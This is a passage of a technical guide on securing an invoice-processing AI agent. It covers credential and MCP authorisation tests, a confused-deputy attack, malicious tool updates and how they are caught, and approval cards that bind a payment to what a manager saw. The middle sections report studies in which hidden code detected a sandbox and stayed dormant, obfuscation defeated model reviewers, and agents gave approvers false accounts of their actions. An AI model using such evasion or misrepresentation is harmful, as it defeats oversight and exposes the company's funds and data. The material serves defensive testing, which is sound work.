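| Stolen token | Copy a valid payment token to the second workload and send the same request from there | Refusal; the original workload can still pay |
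| Wrong service | Present the payment token to the supplier lookup | Refusal |
| Exceeded limits | With a token for 3,200 euros, request 3,201 euros, then a payment to another supplier | Refusal of both |
| Missing actor | Present a token that names the clerk but not the agent | Refusal |
| Expired task | Let the task expire, then request a payment token; separately, use a payment token after its two minutes | Refusal of both |
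| Stop | Stop a task while its harness is waiting for a reply | No further calls to the model or any tool |
| Revocation | Send one-cent payments against a test order every second, then revoke the task token | The last accepted payment falls within the stated time limit |
| Retired agent | Remove a test agent from service, then try each of its credentials | Refusal of all |

The planted-secret test must confirm that the supplier lookup received the key. If the broker never used the key, the search would find nothing even in a system that leaks keys. The tester should also search for common encodings of the key, such as Base64, because logging software often stores request headers in that form.

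For the stolen-token test, the second workload should sign the request with its own private key. If it sent no proof, a service that only checks whether a proof is present would pass the test. The tester should also replay a complete captured request, with its original proof, to check whether the payment service rejects unique numbers it has already accepted.

The revocation test has to measure the time until the payment service stops accepting the token, because the authorisation server may report success within milliseconds while the payment service continues to accept it. The tester should revoke a payment token immediately after the server issues it, since a token revoked one second before it expires will stop working almost at once even if revocation has no effect. The tester should repeat the test several times and record the longest delay.

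## What does the Model Context Protocol guarantee, and what is left to the deployer?

The invoice agent reaches its supplier lookup through MCP. The protocol defines the format of the messages between the harness and the lookup server and sets rules for the tokens sent with them. A server can follow all these rules and still return a false bank account number, so a reviewer needs to know which checks MCP provides and which the company must build.

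### One call to the supplier lookup

The harness is the host, meaning the application that contains the model. According to the architecture description from Model Context Protocol (2026), the host creates clients, each connected to exactly one server. If the company added a second MCP server, the harness would run a second client for it. The connections would be separate, but results from both would enter the same context.

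Under the revision of 28 July 2026, a lookup goes as follows.

1. The client requests the server's tool list. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description for the model and a schema for the arguments.
2. The harness adds the descriptions to the context, and the model proposes a call to supplier_lookup with a supplier's name.
3. The harness checks the proposal, and the client sends it as an HTTP request. The headers contain the protocol version, the method (tools/call), the tool's name and the access token. The body repeats the version, method and name, and adds the argument, a request number and the client's capabilities.
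4. The server validates the token, compares the headers with the body and runs the lookup.
5. The server returns the supplier's record under the same request number. It may instead ask for more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached and a new request number.

In earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake, and the server could recognise later requests by a session ID. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. Any copy of the server can now answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. But Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, warn that teams can no longer rely on connection state to carry context between requests. If the supplier lookup used to check permissions once per session, its developers must now make it check them on every request.

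The new revision also removes the ability to resume a broken reply. The client has to send the call again under a new request number, even though the server may already have carried out the first call. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but if the company moved its payment tool to MCP, the payment service would have to detect the repeated request itself, for example by its invoice number, or it might pay twice.

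### The authorisation rules

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that servers reached over HTTP follow its authorisation rules. It recommends that servers communicating with the client through a local process's standard input and output take their credentials from the environment instead. A supplier lookup that does not require a token can therefore conform to MCP, so the company's acceptance criterion has to make authorisation compulsory.

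Several of the rules protect the authorisation code. After a user consents, the authorisation server sends this code back through the user's browser, and the client exchanges it for a token.

| Rule | Attack it stops | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The client names the intended server when requesting a token, and the server accepts only tokens issued for it | Using a token for another service at the supplier lookup | Must |
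| The server does not forward the client's token to another service | Reaching the supplier database with a token meant for the lookup | Must |
| The client proves that it started the request (PKCE) | Redeeming an intercepted authorisation code | Must |
| The client checks which authorisation server sent the code | Tricking the client into giving one server's code to another | Client must check a name it receives; server should send one |
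| The client uses stored credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them | Collecting the client's secret through a different server | Must |

The first rule predates the new revision, because Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the intended server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that naming the server binds a token to its audience only if the authorisation server supports the feature. If it doesn't, a conforming supplier lookup must reject its tokens, and developers may be tempted to switch off the check to get the agent working.

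Under the second rule, the supplier lookup needs a separate token for the supplier database. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarded tokens can make the database's logs show the wrong identity. Forwarded tokens also let a client bypass the lookup's rate limits and request checks by going straight to the database.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents someone who intercepts only the authorisation code from redeeming it. The client generates a secret, sends a hash of it with the first request, and sends the secret itself when it redeems the code. The client must stop if the authorisation server does not advertise support for PKCE.

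The issuer check still has a gap. The client records the authorisation server's name before opening the browser and compares it, character by character, with the name in the reply. If the reply contains no name, the client rejects it when the server has advertised that it sends one, but otherwise proceeds without the check. A future revision is expected to make the name compulsory, but the company can already require it from its own authorisation server.

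The last rule matters when the supplier lookup switches to a different authorisation server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client must then register again and may not reuse its old credentials. Otherwise, someone who altered the lookup's settings could make the harness send its secret to their own server. Clients that use a web address they control as their identifier are exempt, because any authorisation server can look up that address.

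None of these rules stops someone who steals a valid token for the supplier lookup from using it there. The core specification uses bearer tokens and only recommends short lifetimes, so if the company wants proof of possession, it has to add it.

### A confused deputy at the supplier lookup

The procurement agent would be a confused deputy if it used its own authority to create an order for the invoice agent. An MCP server can misuse a clerk's consent in a similar way. Suppose an outside vendor hosts the supplier database and the lookup server forwards requests to it. The lookup server identifies itself to the vendor with one fixed client ID, whoever is using it, and lets new MCP clients register automatically.

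1. The clerk signs in and agrees that the lookup may read the database. The vendor's authorisation server records this consent in a browser cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the lookup, gives a web address of their own for receiving codes, and emails the clerk a link.
3. The clerk clicks the link. The vendor's server finds the cookie, recognises the lookup's ID and skips the consent page.
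4. The lookup sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads supplier records as the clerk.

PKCE does not help, because the attacker's client started the request and has the secret. The audience check does not help either, because the token is for the supplier lookup.

The lookup can fix this by getting the clerk's consent separately for each client before it sends anyone to the vendor. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the code. The 2026 revision deprecates automatic registration but keeps it for compatibility, so some servers remain exposed. The invoice company has only one client, so it can register that client by hand and then turn automatic registration off.

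### What changed for reviewers

A server now sends its tool list with a lifetime and a cache scope. The lifetime is five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), but it is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before it expires. If the scope is "public", a shared cache may give the list to any user, even when the original request needed a token. The official Python software has safer defaults of a zero lifetime and a "private" scope, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

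A server may also return different tool lists for different tokens. A reviewer should therefore fetch the list with the agent's test credential, because the list returned for an administrator's token may differ from the one the agent receives.

Servers that keep state between calls now return a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. If the supplier lookup stores search results under such a handle, a hostile invoice could contain the handle of another search, and the model might use that one. The server must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and it should tie each handle to the authenticated user. That would not separate two tasks that the agent runs for the same clerk, so the company should also tie handles to tasks. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it. The handle is then effectively a credential that the model can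 read, which defeats credential isolation.

The new headers let a gateway between the harness and the server enforce policy without parsing the body, for example by refusing every tool except supplier_lookup. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also lets a server mark arguments for copying into headers. If the payment tool used MCP, a gateway could check the 5,000-euro limit this way, but the tool would have to take the amount as a whole number of cents or as text, because decimal number fields cannot be marked for copying. Servers should not mark secrets, because everything on the network path that handles the request can read its headers.

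A compromised client could name supplier_lookup in the header, which the gateway would approve, and a tool that edits suppliers in the body, which the server would run. The protocol therefore requires the server to reject any request whose headers and body differ. Older revisions have no such rule, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that declare an older version or none. The gateway should also read the body itself unless the company has tested that the server compares the two.

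Reviewers should also look for deprecated features, including Roots, through which a client specifies which files a server should work with; Sampling, through which a server requests text from the client's model; and Logging. All three will keep working for at least twelve months from July 2026, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), but new systems should not adopt them. The invoice agent needs none of them, and switching off Sampling gives a compromised lookup server one less way to send text to a model. The company should also disable the client's fallback to older protocol revisions, because a server can trigger it by returning an error that the client does not recognise.

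### What MCP does not decide

If the agent requests an unrelated supplier's record while processing the pipe-fittings invoice, a conforming server can return it, because the token is valid, the headers match the body and the argument fits the schema. MCP has no field where the server could check the task's limits, so the company has to rely on the harness's scope check or on limits in the token.

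MCP also provides no way to verify that a tool matches its description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. If a server publishes a schema for its results, the results must follow it. Clients should check that they do, but a false account number in the right format would pass this check.

A client also cannot tell from the protocol whether anyone has reviewed the current tool list. A server that supports change notifications should send them to subscribed clients, but a malicious server can withhold them, and a new version of the code can change a tool's behavior without changing its description. The harness therefore has to compare the list with a reviewed copy, and the company has to control which code runs.

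The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Agents that run unattended, such as those that process invoices overnight, will not follow this recommendation for every call. The deployer must decide which calls need a person's approval and build the enforcement itself.

### Why "read-only" is only a hint

Servers can attach annotations to their tools. Four separate annotations indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server provides none, the client is supposed to assume the riskiest value for each.

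All tool annotations are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool "read-only" and still use it to delete files (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). According to the same post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the specification, each client decides how much weight to give annotations.

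Hosmer is right about any hint that would relax a control. If the harness skips approval for tools marked "read-only", an untrusted server can exempt its own tools. But the harness can still use hints that tighten a control. If it asks for approval when a server marks a tool as destructive, a false hint only wastes some time.

Annotations are more useful on servers that the company runs itself, where they can help decide when to ask for confirmation. But a tool can be accurately labeled "read-only" and still disclose information. The supplier lookup only reads records, yet whoever runs the server learns which suppliers the agent looks up. If the company needs to guarantee that the lookup cannot change records, it should give the server a database account without write permission.

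### Conformance tests

The wrong-service test in the previous section covers token audience. The remaining tests need a test client that can send malformed requests, a test authorisation server, and a stand-in for the supplier database.

| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | Call the lookup with no token, then with an expired one | Error 401 both times |
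| Forwarded token | Make an ordinary call and record the token that reaches the database | It differs from the client's token |
| PKCE | Redeem a code with the wrong secret; then remove PKCE from the authorisation server's advertised features | No token; the client stops |
| Issuer | Return a code under another server's name; then advertise the name but omit it | The client does not redeem either code |
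| Changed authorisation server | Make the lookup name a new authorisation server | The client does not send its old credentials there |
| Confused deputy | After the clerk has consented, try to register a second client and open its link in the same browser | Registration fails, or the lookup asks for consent and names the new client |
| Header mismatch | Name supplier_lookup in the header and another tool in the body | Error 400 with code -32020; neither tool runs |
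| Older version | Send the gateway a request with an old version number, then one with none | Refusal of both |
| State handle | Use one clerk's handle with another clerk's token | Refusal |
| Correct call | Look up a test supplier with a valid token | The correct record |

The header test should send its request directly to the server as well as through the gateway, because a gateway that reads the body would refuse the request before it reached the server. The state-handle test must use a token that is valid for the lookup, so that only the handle can cause the refusal.

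## Is the tool that runs the tool that was reviewed?

Suppose reviewers approve the supplier lookup in November, and its publisher releases an update in December. The harness restarts the server and loads the new code. The tool's name and description are the same and its credential still works, but nobody at the company has read the code that now runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this as one of the protocol's gaps, because a client has no built-in way to check that an approved server is unchanged.

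A reviewer has to distinguish three claims about a tool: which code runs, who published it, and what it does. A hash can establish the first and a signature the second, but neither shows what the code does. The company needs review, testing or proof to establish that, as well as limits that hold if all of these miss something.

### The tool registry

The tool registry lists the tools that the company allows in production. If an outside firm writes the supplier lookup software and the company runs it on its own servers, the entry for that tool might read as follows.

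| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and owner | supplier_lookup; the supplier data manager, by name |
| Publisher and source | The software firm; the address of its code repository |
| Version and digest | 2.4; *D* |
| Permitted effects | Returns one supplier's record per call; changes nothing |
| Destinations | The supplier database only |
| Credential | A read-only database key, which the credential broker holds |
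| Deployments | The invoice agent only |
| Review | Reviewer, date, evidence, date of the next review |
| Status | Approved, suspended or withdrawn |
| Emergency stop | Who may disable the tool, and how |

OpenAI recommends recording each tool's owner, expected effect and approved deployments, and keeping an emergency way to disable it. The company's own review should determine the permitted effects, since a server's annotations are only hints. Each permitted effect also needs a control that enforces it, such as the lookup tool's read-only database account.

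The version number identifies the tool only loosely, because the publisher can later assign the same number to different code.

### The tool digest

A cryptographic hash turns data of any size into a short value. The same data always gives the same value, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives it too. The tool digest *D* applies this to five parts of the reviewed tool:

*D* = hash(hash(*M*), hash(*C*), hash(*L*), hash(*I*), hash(*K*))

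- *M* is the description and the argument schema, in canonical form.
- *C* is the tool's own code.
- *L* is the list of resolved dependencies, meaning every library the tool loads, with its exact version and hash.
- *I* is the image, the package of files from which the server starts the tool.
- *K* is the security-relevant configuration, such as permitted destinations and the name of the credential.

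The image usually contains the code and the libraries, so *I* overlaps with *C* and *L*. Separate hashes still help because the reviewer can use them to see which part of an update to read. In the table below, a prime marks a part that has changed.

| Change | Changed parts | Tool digest | Hash of *M* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sentence in the description | *M*′, usually *C*′ and *I*′ | *D*′ | Changes |
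| A hidden routine in the code | *C*′, *I*′ | *D*′ | Same |
| A new version of one library | *L*′, *I*′ | *D*′ | Same |
| An additional permitted destination | *K*′ | *D*′ | Same |
| Schema fields in another order | None, after canonicalisation | *D* | Same |
| A new key under the same credential name | None | *D* | Same |
| Different code on a remote service that the tool calls | None | *D* | Same |

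The last column shows why a company should not rely on the hash of a description. The description is text for the model, and a publisher can rewrite the whole program without changing that text. Signing the description has the same weakness. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends ETDI, a scheme in which the provider signs a tool's schema, permissions and metadata, and the host checks the signature when it loads the tool and at each call. This check detects changes to the description but misses a provider's changes to the code alone.

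*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a fuller record for coding agents. Its tool certificate contains the tool's declared side effects and hashes of its compiled Python instructions, source and dependencies. The harness recomputes the hashes at every call and, if any don't match, stops before interpreting the arguments. Python stores constants, such as web addresses, separately from the instructions, so someone could redirect the tool's output without changing the instruction hash. The source hash would have to catch that change.

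A digest doesn't cover code that a tool downloads after it starts. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that loads its core functions from an outside content network, whose operator can then swap them. The company has to block such downloads at the network. It also has to have the component that starts the tool compute the digest, since a malicious tool could report the approved value. Finally, it has to prevent anyone from replacing the files between the check and the start. A read-only image that the server fetches by its hash prevents this.

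| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Change one word | The tool does not start |
| Code | Add a harmless line; keep the name, version and description | The tool does not start |
| Dependency | Replace one library, leaving the tool's own code alone | The tool does not start |
| Rollback | Install a withdrawn version with a valid signature | The tool does not start |
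| Late download | Make a test tool fetch code after starting | The network refuses the connection |
| Replacement | Swap the files just after the check | The reviewed code runs, or nothing does |
| Emergency stop | Disable the tool during a task | Calls stop within the stated time |
| Unchanged tool | Restart the approved version | It starts and returns a correct record |

The rollback test matters because an old version with a known flaw was once approved, and its signature is still valid. The registry therefore has to withdraw old digests as well as add new ones.

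### The tool-update study

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a tool's approval isn't tied to its code in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They wrote three small tools, for tidying text, calculating statistics from tables and generating calendar files. Each had a harmless first version and an update that did the same job but also, unasked, sent a file of fake credentials to a test receiver, placed an order with a test service, or overwrote a research note. The extra code ran inside the tool during an ordinary call, so it was not in the model's input and the model made no decision about it.

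The researchers loaded the updates into seven agent frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In all seven, the new code inherited the old version's permissions. Some frameworks asked for confirmation of individual calls, but confirming a call doesn't check the code it runs. Across all experiments, the unauthorised effect occurred in 97.6 per cent of cases, and the agents completed 95.9 per cent of the normal tasks. In the main experiment, which used one model and 2,100 tasks, nearly every attack succeeded and the agents completed 99.6 per cent of normal tasks.

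Kan and colleagues also tried updates that changed the tool's description rather than its code, asking the model to make an additional call. These worked in only 20.2 per cent of cases, but results varied widely by framework. With the same model, Claude Code made the additional call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. A model that resists injected instructions offers some protection against this kind of update, but none against hidden code.

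A review before first use did not help either. The researchers added one to every framework, and it blocked the harmful code whenever they submitted it as a new tool. But the same code got in as an update because nobody repeated the review.

The researchers wrote the tools themselves, set simple tasks, and used only three models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study therefore can't show how often real publishers ship such updates. The small number of models matters less than usual, because the attack only needs the model to call the tool normally. Many of the failures support this, since in 33 calls the model passed a badly formed table and the tool stopped before it did either job.

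### Deciding about an update

Requiring an exact digest would have stopped every malicious update in the study, but also every legitimate one until somebody approved it. The company therefore still needs a way to decide which updates to approve, and Kan and colleagues tested three.

A similarity check accepts an update if the new file differs little enough from the approved one. The researchers compared the three malicious updates with 40 legitimate ones, half of them small edits and half new functions. A threshold strict enough to stop all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of the legitimate ones, including every new function. A threshold that let all 40 through stopped only one of the three. These programs were tiny, so any addition looked large. In the histories of real MCP servers from Amazon and GitHub, the strict threshold blocked only one of 18 updates, but it would also have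 missed malicious code. When the researchers added hidden code to a file from GitHub's server, the distance was 3, far below the strict threshold of 145. The company should not use similarity to approve any update, because a small change can still be malicious.

A language model reviewing code rejected 98.3 per cent of the malicious updates when the code was readable. After the researchers ran the code through a commercial obfuscator, which disguises a program without changing its behaviour, the model rejected 6.7 per cent. The model also needs the whole program. The researchers had it review three readable malicious packages five times each. With the complete source it blocked them in 14 of the 15 reviews, but with a 2,000-character extract it allowed them in all 15.

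The researchers ran three malicious updates in an isolated sandbox, in readable and obfuscated form, and monitored what they did. All 30 runs of these updates raised an alarm, and none of the 30 runs of the harmless versions did. However, a variant that recognised the sandbox and stayed inactive there passed all ten test runs, then carried out its unauthorised action in all ten ordinary runs.

These failures don't fully overlap, since the reviewing model rejected the readable form of the variant that had evaded the sandbox. A company could therefore refuse code it cannot read, then review the source of everything else and run that code in isolation. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner in the study, in effect refuses unreadable code. It rejected all three obfuscated malicious packages and all 20 obfuscated legitimate ones. Rejecting legitimate packages is a serious drawback on an open marketplace,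 but a minor one for a company with four tools whose publishers can supply source code. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because nobody in the study rewrote readable code until it got past the reviewer.

Kan and colleagues regard isolated runs as slow to repeat, at 113 seconds each compared with 18 for a code review. Model fees were less than one US cent per check for either method. A company that updates its tools a few times a year can run both.

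### Signatures and build provenance

A publisher can sign each release, and the company can check the signature with a key it recorded beforehand. Sigstore, a widely used open-source system, ties signatures to a publisher's identity and records them in a public log. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for build provenance, a signed statement of which source and which build system produced a file. Together, signatures and provenance can reveal a file that someone replaced between the publisher and the company, or one that did not come from the stated source.

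Signature checks can't reveal that a publisher has turned malicious or that an attacker has altered the publisher's source code, because the release still carries a genuine signature. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, a maintainer spent about two years earning trust and then put a backdoor into a compression library used across Linux systems.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 signed updates with hidden code for five MCP servers. All passed the signature check and did their advertised job. The researchers then added protections one after another and counted the attack runs in which protected data reached someone who should not have it.

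| Protection | Runs with a leak, of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and recorded key | 114 |
| The same, with labels on what the tool returns | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 |
| Germline execution, the researchers' own design | 0 |

Limiting where a tool can send data doesn't stop it from hiding data in a request it is allowed to make. In one case, a text-recognition tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and attached it to the next invoice it sent for recognition. The recognition service was approved to receive invoices but not salaries. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never blocked the salary sheet sent with the invoice.

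Germline execution starts a disposable copy of the tool for each call, from a clean process that has never held user data. If a call involves destinations with different clearances, each destination gets its own copy, which receives only the data that destination may see. The hidden code still runs but has no other data to leak. Most calls need one copy and take 10 to 49 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on correct labels and a sandbox that the code cannot escape. It covers only disclosure, so the supplier lookup could still return a false bank account.

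### Estimating what a tool does

Aun and colleagues also tried to find the hidden code before it ran. A static scan flagged only 1 of the 52 malicious releases after obfuscation, and a short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gathers several kinds of evidence about a tool and converts it into facts such as "connects to the network" or "does something its description omits". Written logic rules then reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones that kept the original descriptions.

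| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus calls to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects seen in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source | 7 | 2 |

The rules did no better than chance with the description alone. They did best with the first three kinds of evidence, reaching 88 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 penalises both missed threats and false alarms, and its best value is 1). Source analysis exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two harmless ones, including a terminal controller, which has to run programs to work. The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, so even a correct verdict created some work for the tool's owner.

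Sixteen tools are too few for a reliable error rate, and two misses out of eight would be too many for a tool involved in handling the company's money. The facts may be more useful than the verdicts. If the company collects them for versions 2.4 and 2.5 of the supplier lookup, it can spot a new network connection, and the owner can ask the publisher to explain it.

ToolGuardian also checks individual calls against the current task, and it judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. They say the result shows that the rules and scenarios agree, not that the rules would cover a real deployment.

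### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike tests, which sample a program's inputs, a proof can cover every input within its stated range. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs show that 239 entry points into these libraries cannot crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to trust the model that wrote them. The project also found bugs that tests had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

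For the invoice agent, such proofs would help most with the mailbox tool, which opens attachments from strangers. An attacker could send a malformed file to crash the library that reads it, and perhaps take control of the library. The attack would fail if a proof covers the flaw it exploits.

A proof that a program cannot crash does not rule out a routine that quietly copies invoices to an approved address, because that routine can run without crashing. To rule it out, somebody first has to write down what the tool may send and to whom. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times report on companies building such systems, that verification starts from a formal specification of how the software should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything. The payment service is a good candidate for a proof because its acceptance criterion on orders, amounts and accounts is already a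 short specification, and a proof would cover every request rather than only the six the tester sends.

A proof also applies to only one compiled program. Anthropic's current proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux, and the company's servers probably run something else. The registry should store the property, the assumptions and the hash of the proved program together, so that it is clear when the proof doesn't cover an updated program.

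### When the company cannot hash the code

Suppose the software firm runs the supplier lookup itself and gives customers only a web address. The company can still hash the description and schema, *M*, each time it connects, and check the server's certificate. It cannot check *C*, *L* or *I*. The firm could change the code an hour after a review, or run different code for different customers. A provenance statement would show how the firm built a file, but the company cannot tell whether that file is the one answering its requests.

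Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a check for tool servers that somebody else runs. The server publishes a signed document that states its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first call, the host checks that the signing key is on the host's fixed list, that the key is authorized for that sensitivity level, that the signature is valid, and that the server's address is correct. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others, even if the server advertises them.

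Metere had a language model invent 27,025 different tool names to get past the list and forge 14,378 documents. The host refused them all and sent no network requests for forbidden tools. More attempts could hardly have changed the result, because the host compares names exactly and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of hand-designed tests was more informative, since it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which had accepted a valid document from the wrong address.

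The proposal came out of an attempt to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no such document, so the host relies on a locally signed configuration with a short list of permitted tools. A request to delete every message fails even if Google's server offers a tool for it.

The signed document contains no hash of the server's code, and Metere leaves it to other controls to handle changes after admission and misbehaviour by a permitted tool. The registry entry for a remote lookup should therefore have "code not verified" in place of the digest, and the company should plan for a server that returns false data. It can limit what it sends to the supplier's name and ask the firm hosting the lookup for its threat model and past security audits, as OpenAI suggests for outside vendors. Most importantly, the company has to keep its own record of suppliers' bank accounts. If the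 same firm hosted both the lookup and the database that the payment service consults, one compromised server could supply a false account and then confirm it.

The same reasoning applies to confidentiality. Aun and colleagues cannot run a remote tool in disposable copies, so they treat each of its replies as possibly containing anything the server was ever allowed to access. In their test, this stopped a leak but also blocked three public posts by a benign tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

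### The cost of delaying security patches

Pinning a tool to a fixed digest preserves its flaws along with its reviewed behaviour. Once the publisher releases a security patch, attackers can compare the two versions and find the flaw in the old one, which the company is still running.

The number of patches is likely to grow. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic reported on 2 November 2026 that it had notified 680 open-source projects of 5,087 vulnerabilities found with its models. It knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities. Patches for many of the rest will presumably arrive as updates to libraries that other software depends on, and each update will change *L* and therefore *D*.

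Security patches should also be reviewed, because otherwise a malicious publisher would call every update a security patch. The company can shorten the wait by setting a deadline for reviewing patches, say two working days, and by asking the publisher for the fix without any new features, so that the reviewer has only a few lines to read. If the deadline passes, the tool's owner has to suspend it or accept the risk in their own name. However urgent the patch is, the new version should start with the old one's permissions and destinations.

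How long a patch can wait depends on who can reach the flaw. Anyone who can send an email can reach a bug in the mailbox tool's PDF reader, so the company may have to switch the tool off and have clerks enter invoices by hand for a day. The same bug in a library that the supplier lookup includes but never calls can wait for the normal review. The team can rehearse the urgent case with a harmless test patch, measuring the time from its release until the new digest is running and the server rejects the old one.

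## Does the action that runs match the action that was approved?

Even the correct version of a tool can carry out a different action from the one a person approved. Suppose the supplier of pipe fittings has changed banks, the company has updated the supplier's record, and an invoice for 4,200 euros then arrives. The agent may normally pay this amount by itself, but the company requires a manager to approve the first payment to any new account. The manager approves it at 10:00, and the payment service receives the final request at 10:04. The account, the amount, the order or the tool could change in those four minutes. An approval worded only as "the invoice agent may pay" would cover all of those changes.

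### What a bound approval contains

A bound approval is valid for one exact action, requester and period, and works once. It is a signed record:

*B* = sign(*a*, *r*, *D*, *p*, *t*, *s*, *e*, *n*)

- *a* is the action in canonical form, with all its arguments: pay 4,200.00 euros against one purchase order.
- *r* is the resolved target, meaning the actual bank account and not just the supplier's name.
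- *D* is the digest of the reviewed payment tool.
- *p* is the principal and the agent acting for it: accounts payable, through the invoice agent.
- *t* is the task of settling this invoice.
- *s* is the state that the decision relied on, such as the current versions of the order and the supplier's record.
- *e* is the expiry time, 10:15.
- *n* is a one-time number that no other approval shares.

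The signature comes from the manager's private key. The payment service may pay only if the signature is valid, the first six fields match the current values, *e* has not passed, and nobody has used or revoked *n*. The approval goes through five stages.

1. Issue. The harness sends the proposed payment to the payment service, which applies its ordinary rules and finds that a manager must decide. The service looks up the account itself and stores the complete record. The harness receives only an identifier.
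2. Display. The service shows the stored record to the manager on a page that the agent cannot write to.
3. Consent. The manager agrees, and the manager's device signs a hash of the record.
4. Check at execution. The harness asks for the payment by its identifier, and the service compares the record with the current values.
5. Consumption. In a single database transaction, the service marks *n* as used and enters the payment in its ledger for sending to the bank. Either both happen or neither does.

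In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway called ASU that works in much the same way. It takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and about as long to verify the approval, so nearly all of the delay is the manager's reading time.

A tester can check the matching by approving a test payment and then making one change at a time.

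| Change after approval | Field | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The request names another account | *r* | Refusal |
| Someone edits the supplier's record again | *s* | Refusal |
| The amount becomes 4,210 euros, or 4,190 | *a* | Refusal |
| An update replaces the payment tool | *D* | Refusal |
| Someone cancels the order | *s* | Refusal |
| Another agent presents the approval | *p* | Refusal |
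| The request arrives at 10:16 | *e* | Refusal |
| The harness sends the request twice | *n* | One payment |
| Nothing changes | None | One payment |

Refusing even a lower amount is justified because 4,190 euros could reflect a credit note that the manager has not seen. A routine update to the payment tool will also cancel any unused approvals, but each approval lasts only 15 minutes, so the manager will rarely have to repeat more than one or two.

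### Faithful display

The manager's device signs a hash without showing what it stands for, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the manager saw the right payment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers have already made approval prompts misrepresent the actions behind them. Code that the agent cannot influence therefore has to build the prompt from the stored record. The prompt should show every argument that affects the outcome, and two different payments should never look the same. European rules for remote payments similarly require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that a change to either invalidate the authentication code.

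Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers on 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, in which the agent gave a false account of what it was doing. When one approver saw only the agent's description, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 per cent when it saw a card generated from the actual call. A second approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one, and the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The invoice company should therefore leave the agent's explanation off its approval card.

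Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 30 per cent of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how often human managers would catch an attack.

Irshad and colleagues built a similar card for agents that operate a web browser. Just before the browser acts, trusted code rereads the type of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount, and stops the action if any differs from what the user approved. Across 293 trials with five models, attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of cases without an approval prompt, 72 per cent with an ordinary one and none with the card. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80 per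 cent without any prompt. The "user" was again a program, which refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. The trials therefore show that the card flagged the attacks that reached it, but they did not test whether a busy person would have refused them.

ASU shows its card on the user's phone. In the experiments, using the phone gave no measurable protection beyond showing a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but none of the experiments gave the attacker control of that computer's display. The invoice agent runs on a server and the manager works at another machine, so the company already has this separation.

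### Exact matching in practice

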